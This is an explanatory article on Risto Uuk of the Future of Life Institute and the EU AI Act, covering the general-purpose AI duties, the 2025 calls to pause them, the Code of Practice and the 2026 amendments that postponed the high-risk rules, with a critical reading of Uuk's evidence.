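# Risto Uuk on enforcing the EU AI Act and the calls to delay it

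## Who Risto Uuk is and how the AI Act takes effect

Risto Uuk is Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. Much of his work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2025, companies asked for a pause to the rules on general-purpose AI models, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to simplify it and postpone other parts. People also still disagree about whether the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, can enforce the rules. Uuk has publicly taken part in the debates over both delay and enforcement.

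The Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*, his staff biography, lists a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, earlier work at the World Economic Forum, and research for the European Commission on trustworthy AI. Uuk sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board. He is also writing a doctorate at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, on assessing and mitigating systemic risks from general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*, his contributor page on the technology policy site. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, and its strictest rules on models address the same subject as his doctorate.

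Many people who follow the Act know Uuk through the EU AI Act Newsletter, which he runs and FLI publishes every two weeks. FLI says the newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers. Most of it summarizes what others have done or written, and those summaries are not evidence of Uuk's own opinion. For example, Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported that the Commission had opened a consultation on draft guidelines for high-risk systems.

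FLI credits Uuk with contributing to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI (GPAI) and systemic risk. A GPAI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Politecnico di Torino's announcement of a talk by Uuk describes his contribution as part of a collaborative process. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives Uuk's own account of how the provisions came about. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for a system that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. It had no good way to deal with a single model that could be used in thousands of applications. FLI and other organisations pointed this out in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

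The lawmaking then took over two years. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of national governments in late 2021, suggested that GPAI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. The Council agreed on some obligations late that year, the European Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions in December 2023. On this account, FLI was early but not alone, and governments and Parliament settled the rules. FLI's biography does not credit Uuk with any particular clause.

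He nonetheless has a stake in what happens to them, because FLI campaigns on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* lists policy engagement as part of the organisation's work, alongside grantmaking and educational outreach. In an interview with The Creative Process, Uuk named extinction and mass surveillance among the outcomes to avoid. FLI also took part in drafting the Code of Practice, which GPAI companies can follow to show that they comply. FLI therefore has obvious reasons to want the rules applied on time and in full. Readers can check Uuk's dates and legal claims against the text of the Act, but his judgements about whether the rules work, or are worth what they cost, need support from people who have less invested in them.

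### Rules for models and rules for high-risk systems

People debating a delay often confuse two sets of rules. The GPAI rules apply to a model itself, however people later use it. OpenAI, for example, has duties for the models behind ChatGPT whether a customer uses them to write poems or to summarise contracts. The high-risk rules apply to an AI system used in a particular sensitive setting, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, an example given in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

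The Act distinguishes between models and systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. High-risk systems are either those used in the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, or AI in products, such as medical devices, that already come under the EU product legislation listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must, among other things, set up risk management, keep logs, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible.

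Both sets of rules can apply to one product. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a model it licenses from a large AI developer. The developer has to meet the GPAI rules for the model, and the recruitment firm has to meet the high-risk rules for the tool. If the developer sold such a tool itself, it would have to meet both. Delaying the high-risk rules therefore gives the recruitment firm more time but doesn't change the developer's duties for the model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a delay also doesn't directly affect the AI Office's enforcement powers over GPAI providers.

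### What the Act requires of GPAI providers

A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere, so the large American developers are covered. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a rough indicator from the Act's preamble, which is that the model has at least a billion parameters (the numerical values it acquires in training) and was trained on a large amount of data.

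Every GPAI provider has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full:

- Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
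- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their rights.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public, but the copyright and training-summary duties still apply. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption.

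The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The Commission estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. It can change the threshold as the technology develops, and it can designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold, which can be before training ends.

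Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

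Article 53 largely requires documentation and disclosure, and a company could meet most of it without changing how its model behaves. Article 55 can require a company to change the model or the safeguards around it. Postponing the whole GPAI chapter would suspend both, although the reasons for allowing more time to prepare a training summary may not justify more time to assess whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

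### When the rules apply and when the Commission can enforce them

The original timetable spread the two sets of rules over three successive Augusts.

| Date | GPAI models | High-risk systems, as first planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties apply | No high-risk duties yet |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties | Rules due for sensitive uses, such as hiring |
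| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Rules due for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The GPAI column is still correct, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The first two rows differ because a duty can apply before it is enforceable. A company that ignores a duty that applies is in breach, but the duty is enforceable only once an authority has the power to investigate the breach and act on it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows how the Act separates the two dates. The GPAI duties are in Chapter V, which is on a list of chapters that apply from 2 August 2025. The article on fines for GPAI providers is an explicit exception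 to that list, and Chapter IX, which contains the Commission's powers to supervise and investigate these providers, is not on it. The fines article and Chapter IX therefore both fall under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

Uuk says the duties were "without teeth" that year. Soares (2026) likewise reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the obligations started in 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from August 2026.

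A company that released a new model in October 2025 without publishing a summary of its training content was in breach from the day of release, but the Commission could not fine it until August 2026. A company whose model was already on the market in June 2025 has until August 2027 to make that model comply. "Delaying the rules" could therefore mean several things. Postponing the August 2025 date would have lifted the duty itself, while postponing the August 2026 date would have kept the duty in place but extended the period in which companies could not be fined for breaching it. Neither date was postponed, and the AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

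### Guidelines, harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

The Act gives little technical detail. For example, it requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify which tests to run. Three kinds of document fill in such detail, but only the Act creates legal duties for companies.

The Commission writes the guidelines, which explain how it interprets the law. The GPAI guidelines cover questions such as who counts as the provider when several companies develop a model together. They also cover companies that adapt someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these companies do not automatically take on all of a provider's duties. Guidelines are not binding, but a company would be unwise to ignore them. The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, and the Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference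 to the Commission, so the Commission both writes the guidelines and enforces the GPAI rules.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company may comply in another way, but if it follows the standards, it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standards cover. Standards matter to both sets of rules, but the high-risk rules have depended on them more visibly. The standards' late arrival was one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules.

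The Code of Practice is meant to help GPAI providers until harmonised standards are available. The AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text from submissions by nearly a thousand stakeholders. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls it a set of non-binding guidelines. That description is fair, but it could lead readers to confuse the code with the Commission's own guidelines.

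The Code gives a provider less legal protection than a standard would. A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission may take a provider's adherence into account when it monitors compliance, and may count commitments under the Code in the provider's favour when it sets a fine. The original Act also let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that step, on the ground that codes have too limited a legal effect to need it.

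Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. More than twenty companies had signed by July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has the same duties as the others but must use other adequate means to satisfy the Commission. Uuk accepts that critics have reason to ask whether regulation can rely so heavily on a voluntary document. He answers that, whatever its flaws, the Code allows expectations to change without amending the law.

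The Code was also late. The Act called for it to be ready by 2 May 2025, to give providers three months before their duties began. It came out on 10 July, which left them 23 days.

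## The 2025 request to pause the rules for general-purpose AI

The Code's delay gave companies and several governments their best argument for postponing the GPAI rules. The delay mattered because the Act sets only high-level duties, and the Code offers guidance on how to meet them in practice, as the European Parliament's research service explained (EPRS, 2025).

### The calls for a pause

Governments were discussing a pause before the best-known industry letters appeared. At a meeting of EU ministers in early June 2025, Poland, which then chaired the Council, proposed a way to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the meeting that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act", according to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.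 The Czech deputy industry minister wanted to delay every part not yet in place by two years. Spain's digital minister supported simpler rules but opposed stopping the clock.

Virkkunen did not specify which parts she meant. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, reported that discussions inside the Commission had so far concerned only the high-risk rules. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wanted the option of a pause for GPAI too, but only if the Code was not ready when the duties began. He warned against a pause without conditions. Even a conditional pause carried a risk, since companies help write the technical standards and might work more slowly if finishing late would postpone the rules.

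Standerski also acknowledged a timing problem. Changing a date in the Act requires new legislation, and the Commission did not plan to propose any until the last quarter of 2025, after the GPAI duties had begun. He suggested that in the meantime the Commission could informally agree not to take governments to court for failing to apply the law. That would have helped OpenAI or Mistral little, because the GPAI duties apply directly to companies and the Commission itself enforces them.

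On 30 June about thirty founders and investors published a letter asking for a pause. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. Executives of the AI startups Lovable and Synthesia signed. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) summarised the request as a pause until companies had legal clarity. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, argued that big firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff but startups could not. She expected less innovation, more concentration and some startups moving abroad.

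A Synthesia executive added that without a common baseline each member state would interpret the rules in its own way. This is less of a concern for GPAI than for high-risk systems, because one authority, the AI Office, supervises all the model providers. Elf's point about cost is also too broad, because a startup does not become a GPAI provider just by building a product on another company's model. It might if it adapts the model, but in June 2025 the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on when that would happen.

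The chief executives' letter followed on 3 July. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group launched with the investment firm General Catalyst, and its roughly fifty signatories included leaders of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) quotes their request for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both the high-risk and the GPAI rules. They wanted companies to have time to prepare and the EU to simplify the rules before the main duties took effect.

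The wish for simplification is harder to answer than the complaint about the Code. The Commission had already announced that it would propose changes to its digital laws later that year, so a company that set up its compliance work in the summer of 2025 risked paying for something the amended law would no longer require. The wish for simplification also helps to explain the length of the pause, since a ten-week delay to the Code hardly justifies two years. The Act already allowed two years, until August 2027, for models on the market (Chee, 2025), so the pause would have made most difference to new models.

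### The Commission's answer

The Commission refused the next day. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He said the Commission was legally bound to enforce the dates because Parliament and the Council had written them into the Act, but he did not argue that the dates were good.

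Regnier was more flexible about the Code. He told the briefing that the Commission would present it within days but could discuss when to "implement" it, and was considering the end of 2025. When a journalist asked what it meant to implement a voluntary document, Regnier said the date by which signatories would commit themselves was open to discussion. He gave no date for the standards, which he said mattered mainly for the high-risk rules.

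### Caroli and Uuk's reply

Six days later, Tech Policy Press published the fullest statement of Uuk's position on the pause, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). Caroli and Uuk urged the Commission to resist "delay tactics". They disclosed that FLI had taken part in drafting the Code. Laura Caroli, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had spent ten years advising a member of the European Parliament. The article does not separate Uuk's views from hers.

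Their main legal point is correct. The duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and the Code only helps companies to meet them. Article 56, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also supports their point, though they do not mention this. It allowed the Commission to issue common rules of its own if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. Lawmakers foresaw that the Code might be missing and provided a substitute for it without postponing the duties.

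But a duty can bind a company before the company has a practical way to comply, as the founders complained. The problem was more serious for some duties than for others. A provider could write technical documentation or a copyright policy from the text of the Act and improve it later, but it could not finish the summary of its training content without the AI Office's template. Under Article 55, a company could run safety tests in good faith and still not know whether the AI Office would consider them state of the art.

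In its answers to common questions, the European Commission accepts that signatories may need time to carry out everything in the Code, such as the cybersecurity measures, because the Code appeared so shortly before August. If a signatory does not do everything at once, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and help it to catch up. Even the authority that would enforce the rules therefore seems to accept that three weeks was not enough for full implementation. Caroli and Uuk's claim that "the timelines are reasonable" holds only because of this leniency and the year without fines.

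#### Whether the tools were ready

Caroli and Uuk wrote that the Code was "now ready", and the Commission published it hours later. By then, participants in the drafting had seen an overview of the final text at a closing meeting on 3 July, while companies outside that process had only the three public drafts, the last of them from March. The Code also still needed approval from the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states. They approved it on 1 August, one day before the duties applied.

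Their broader statement that "the compliance tools are ready" was premature. The European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, eight days after the article and fifteen before the duties began. A company that had adapted someone else's model needed these guidelines to find out whether the Commission would consider it a provider. Only a company that makes significant modifications takes on the duties, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The answer was never in doubt for large developers such as Google or Anthropic, but smaller companies had about two weeks to act on the guidelines.

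Poland's test, though, did not justify pausing the GPAI rules. Standerski had asked for the Code to be in place when the duties began, and it was, but only just. A pause would have been justified only under a stricter test, such as requiring the three months the Act had intended between the Code and the duties.

Caroli and Uuk also argued that the drafters had already weakened the Code to satisfy industry. Model providers had their own workshops, while civil society did not. As evidence of weakening, Caroli and Uuk cited EU lawmakers' warnings and a coalition of campaign groups. Such warnings had circulated for months. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March, objected to using a Code to narrow a law that legislators had agreed. Others thought the drafts went too far. A critic writing in Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, warned in April that the Code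 could become a "Trojan horse" for adding to the Act's duties. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported that the technology industry group CCIA called even the final version a disproportionate burden. The providers' privileged access is well established and makes it harder for them to complain that nobody consulted them, but it does not show that the Code was easy to apply.

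Complying without signing the Code also depended on the Code more than Caroli and Uuk implied. They were right that a provider may comply by other means, but the AI Office expects such a provider to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code and accounting for the gaps. The provider may also receive more requests for information. A company that never intended to sign therefore still had reason to wait for the text.

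#### How long companies had known

Caroli and Uuk wrote that companies had known the date "since at least June 2024, when the AI Act was published". The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The mistake may come from the date on the signed Act, 13 June 2024, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. Companies still had more than a year's notice of the date and the outline of their duties, but they did not have the details until July 2025.

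#### Who faces the strictest duties

Caroli and Uuk had good reason to say that only a handful of companies face the strictest duties, since Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk. They added that many of these companies already followed voluntary safety commitments made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They treated this as a sign of "progress toward AI Act compliance", which is a modest claim and probably fair.

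The companies were not necessarily already doing what the Act requires. A company decides what goes into its voluntary framework and can rewrite it, but it cannot change Article 55, and the Commission can eventually fine it for a breach. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) described the Code as the first major attempt anywhere to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures. If that is right, the move from the voluntary Seoul commitments to the EU's rules was substantial.

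Caroli and Uuk also cited the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, which had acknowledged during the Paris summit that the Code largely matched industry best practice. Only the second draft existed then. The third came out in March and the final text in July, so the Forum cannot have been endorsing the version companies were about to sign. If the later drafts were weaker, as Caroli and Uuk believed, the comparison may still hold for the safety measures, but the Forum's remark alone does not establish it.

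Caroli and Uuk conceded that companies had more to do on transparency and copyright. They thought any provider could manage those duties but that "the willingness to do it" was missing. But those duties apply to every GPAI provider, including small European ones, so the argument about a handful of companies does not cover them. Caroli and Uuk did not estimate what the work would cost a small provider, though an estimate would have been the most direct answer to Elf.

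#### Fines and the cost of waiting

Caroli and Uuk expected the AI Office to start with dialogue and to fine companies only after a year, and then for clear breaches. This matched the law, and it considerably weakens the case for a pause because companies had a year to correct early mistakes. A two-year pause would have moved the start of the duties to August 2027, a year after fines were due to begin.

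Keeping the August 2025 date also mattered less because there would be no fines for the first year, but the date still had some practical effect. Developers of the most advanced models had to notify the AI Office about those models, and the Commission expected providers of new models to work informally with its technical staff. A pause would have removed the legal basis for that early contact.

Caroli and Uuk wrote that delay would undermine legal certainty, deter investment and penalise companies that had prepared early. They did not name any such companies or cite investment figures. Virkkunen raised a similar concern about legal certainty in June, when she told ministers that the debate about postponement had itself created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. In August, Bertuzzi (2025) described companies in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the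 EU AI Act* as stuck in "regulatory limbo" over a possible delay to the high-risk rules.

This is good evidence that prolonged talk of delay does harm, but weaker evidence against a short delay that is decided quickly. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews that a pause could help everyone involved as long as companies kept preparing. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, also found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Neither view supports the two-year delay that the chief executives wanted.

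#### What the polls asked

The article is weakest on public opinion. Caroli and Uuk wrote that, according to surveys, a large majority of people in France, Germany and Spain believed the Commission should "proceed with implementation as planned". The best match is a survey that YouGov ran in those countries between 5 and 16 June 2025. People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe, two campaign groups that want tougher action against large technology companies, commissioned it and announced the results a week before the article appeared.

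YouGov questioned more than 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Spain. About two-thirds thought Europe should enforce its laws on Big Tech even if this damaged relations with President Trump, and 13 to 14 percent thought the opposite, according to People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025). The campaigners' announcement covers competition law, Google's advertising business and Trump, but does not mention the AI Act or the August date.

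Reports of the results also differ. The campaigners reported that 42 percent of respondents in France, 47 percent in Germany and 38 percent in Spain found enforcement too relaxed. *New polls shows Europeans want tougher EU enforcement on Big Tech* (Corlin, 2025) gave 63, 59 and 49 percent for the same survey, perhaps because one set of figures leaves out people without an opinion. Either way, a respondent could want stricter enforcement against Google and have no view on when a model developer should publish a training summary.

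YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, which appeared later in 2025, provides better evidence. In each of seven EU countries, between 55 and 73 percent of people considered effective regulation of AI more important than encouraging its development. This supports Caroli and Uuk's general claim that Europeans want AI governed, but it doesn't show whether they would have objected to a delay.

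### What happened after the article

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned. Most of the large Western developers signed the Code, including Mistral, whose chief executive had a few weeks earlier signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. Google, which had also wanted a delay, signed but warned of the Act's unintended consequences. Meta declined to sign. In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still included no Chinese developer.

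xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected especially to the copyright provisions, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. This fits Caroli and Uuk's observation that companies were closer to the safety rules than to those on transparency and copyright. It fits less well with their view that the remaining obstacle was willingness, since xAI objected to the substance of the copyright rules.

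They were right about the Code's publication and about how the first year would work. Signatories got time to adjust, and companies that stayed out had to explain themselves another way. The signatures also weaken the founders' claim that the rules did not exist in workable form, at least for the companies that signed. They do not prove compliance, because a signature is only a promise and the Commission could not yet investigate whether a company was keeping it. Some companies may have signed mainly for the lighter scrutiny, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

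Caroli and Uuk predicted that delay would deter investment and punish early movers. This remains untested for GPAI because the EU never delayed those rules, so companies that prepared for August 2025 did not see competitors gain extra time. The founders forecast that startups would leave, but the list of signatories cannot show whether they did. The companies on it chose to stay in the European market, and a startup that gave up on developing a model would never have appeared there.

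## Simplifying the AI Act and the digital omnibus

The chief executives who asked for a two-year pause also wanted the EU to simplify the AI Act. Uuk had addressed simplification six weeks earlier, in a Fortune opinion article published on 20 May 2025 and written with Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the venture fund Plural and an early executive at Skype. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argued that ordinary bureaucracy holds back European start-ups and that weakening AI safeguards would not help them. Tamkivi's experience investing in young companies gives the argument some weight, since founders and investors wrote one of the letters asking for a pause.

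### Red tape in Estonia and Belgium

Uuk and Tamkivi's main example is founding a company. In Estonia, where both come from, a founder fills in an online form in ten minutes and pays about €200. In Belgium, a founder pays over €1,000 in notary fees and has to attend meetings in person to open a bank account. The process can take weeks there, and months in Greece or Italy. A company that then expands abroad meets new national requirements when it hires, raises capital or serves customers. Uuk and Tamkivi wanted every member state to recognise documents issued in another.

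EU-level rules are the same in Estonia and Belgium, so the difference must come from national law and practice. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show what EU rules cost. Founders in Tallinn and Brussels would both have to comply with the AI Act, however quickly they registered their companies.

Uuk and Tamkivi relied on Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, for their wider claim. She blames Europe's weakness in technology on the lack of a true digital single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk and a failure to attract talent. They also cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which partly undercuts their claim because, by their own account, Draghi listed regulatory complexity among the main barriers.

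Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, later took a similar view to Uuk and Tamkivi's. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, they argued that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag in AI, since many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. This is a good argument about the past, but companies may also hold back investment because of a law they expect. The European AI Forum (2025), which speaks for European AI companies, disagreed with Uuk and Tamkivi. In a position paper that October, it blamed existing EU law for holding those companies back, citing compliance costs, fragmented rules and poor access to data.

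### The case for third-party testing

Uuk and Tamkivi's case is stronger on the GPAI safety duties. They estimated that about ten companies worldwide build models capable enough to face these duties, and that all of them can afford to comply. Relaxing the duties would not help a founder waiting on a Belgian notary. They compared relaxing them to dropping checks for hazardous materials in Chinese toys in the hope that Europe would export more toys.

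Uuk and Tamkivi particularly defended third-party testing, in which an independent organisation checks whether a model is safe. Drug companies must test new medicines in trials overseen by a regulator, and aviation and finance also rely on independent checks. They argued that such checks build public trust and investor confidence. They called it "ludicrous" to suggest that the largest AI developers could not manage them, especially as leading companies had made safety commitments to the White House and at international summits.

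They called third-party testing a "key requirement" that applies under certain conditions, but Article 55 of the Act only requires a provider to evaluate its model and leaves open who does the evaluation. The provisions on outside testers were in the Code of Practice, which was still a draft in May 2025 and which no company has to sign.

#### The expert survey

As evidence, they cited a survey that Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues published in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The Fortune article named the four institutions behind the survey, including FLI, but did not mention that Uuk was its lead author. Three of the six authors worked at FLI.

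The researchers approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In August 2024, 76 of them completed the survey. They considered 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take, such as protecting whistleblowers or filtering dangerous outputs. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other public health risks, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

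Between 62 and 87 percent of respondents agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. Almost two-thirds put audits among their ten measures. Agreement was slightly higher for reporting safety incidents, at 70 to 91 percent.

These figures show that the respondents favoured outside testing in principle. The researchers had told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Critics of the AI Act doubt these assumptions. The survey also largely left out cost, and the researchers warned that agreement with a measure did not amount to support for adopting it. The results therefore cannot refute the complaint that testing is too burdensome.

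Uuk and Tamkivi also wrote that nearly all the experts "said it was technically feasible". In fact, respondents could mark a measure as "not feasible" if the science behind it was too immature, and 98 percent did not do so for audits, which is weaker evidence than if they had said audits were feasible. Some respondents commented that auditors lacked standard methods for evaluating models.

The sample leaned towards people likely to favour oversight. About 80 percent were academics and non-profit staff. People from industry made up 17 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who answered, about six people. Uuk and colleagues acknowledged this skew and called for data on what the measures cost and whether they reduce incidents.

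Since then, the UK government's AI Security Institute has shown that outsiders can test an advanced model quickly. In 2026 it took six days to publish tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from the Future of Life Institute, reported this, citing an article by Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain, who added that such testing still depends on developers' goodwill. The tests support Uuk's claim about feasibility but don't show how much harm testing prevents.

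### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed its amendments to the Act, the digital omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to apply once standards and other support were available, or on a set final date if that came first. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) put the longest delay at 16 months. The European Parliament and the Council turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones.

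| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk: sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Once support was ready, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Once support was ready, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

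A parliamentary spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that fixed dates should make the rules clearer and more predictable. Fixed dates also avoid giving companies a reason to finish the standards late, which was a risk of Poland's conditional pause too. But the high-risk rules will start on those dates even if the standards are not ready.

Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45. Its talks with the Council then broke down over whether machinery and medical devices should follow their own product laws instead of the AI Act. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and formally approved it in June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

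Besides moving dates, the omnibus took machinery largely out of the AI Act and obliged the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It softened the duty on companies to train their staff in AI, extended some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

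The GPAI duties stayed on schedule, as Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, noted. Industry had wanted these duties changed, and the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the proposal neither raised the computing threshold for systemic risk nor fixed the copyright provisions, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The outcome matched the distinction that Uuk and Tamkivi had drawn in one respect, since the largest developers got no extra time to meet the GPAI duties. However, they could benefit from a separate change that gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to start marking AI-generated content.

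### Why the high-risk standards were late

The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed that date. Legislators acknowledged the delay in the preamble to the omnibus without explaining it. At least part of it comes from the way the bodies work, because national delegations have to agree on each text. The Commission also made its request in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, and the drafters had to turn broad legal aims, such as preventing discrimination, into technical specifications for products as different as recruitment software and medical devices.

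In autumn 2025, less than a year before the first high-risk rules were due, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up their work on standards, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

Public authorities were also late. Many member states had not set up the bodies to supervise high-risk systems or approve the organisations that inspect them. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies could comply without a standard, but not knowing whether their products were covered made it harder to prepare.

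### The case for postponement

Draghi, the most prominent backer of a delay, urged the EU in September 2025 to pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. Germany's digital ministry proposed a one-year extension in a draft paper that autumn. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE said the need for a high-risk delay was widely acknowledged, but it also wanted deeper changes.

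Parliament and the Council accepted the practical argument for delay. In the amending law, they justified the new dates on the grounds that late standards and missing national authorities could significantly increase costs. Until the standards arrive, a small company has to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act, and it may have to redo the work afterwards.

The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from ERT, a group of large European companies, cites compliance costs of €319,000 and €600,000. The lower figure comes from the Commission's original impact assessment. The higher one draws on a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, whose parent firm helped to launch the chief executives' letter. That figure includes more than €200,000 for outside certification. A company selling CV-sorting software would not have to pay for this, because biometric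 systems are the only sensitive uses that can need an outside assessor. But even a fraction of the lower figure would be a larger burden for a start-up than a Belgian notary's fee.

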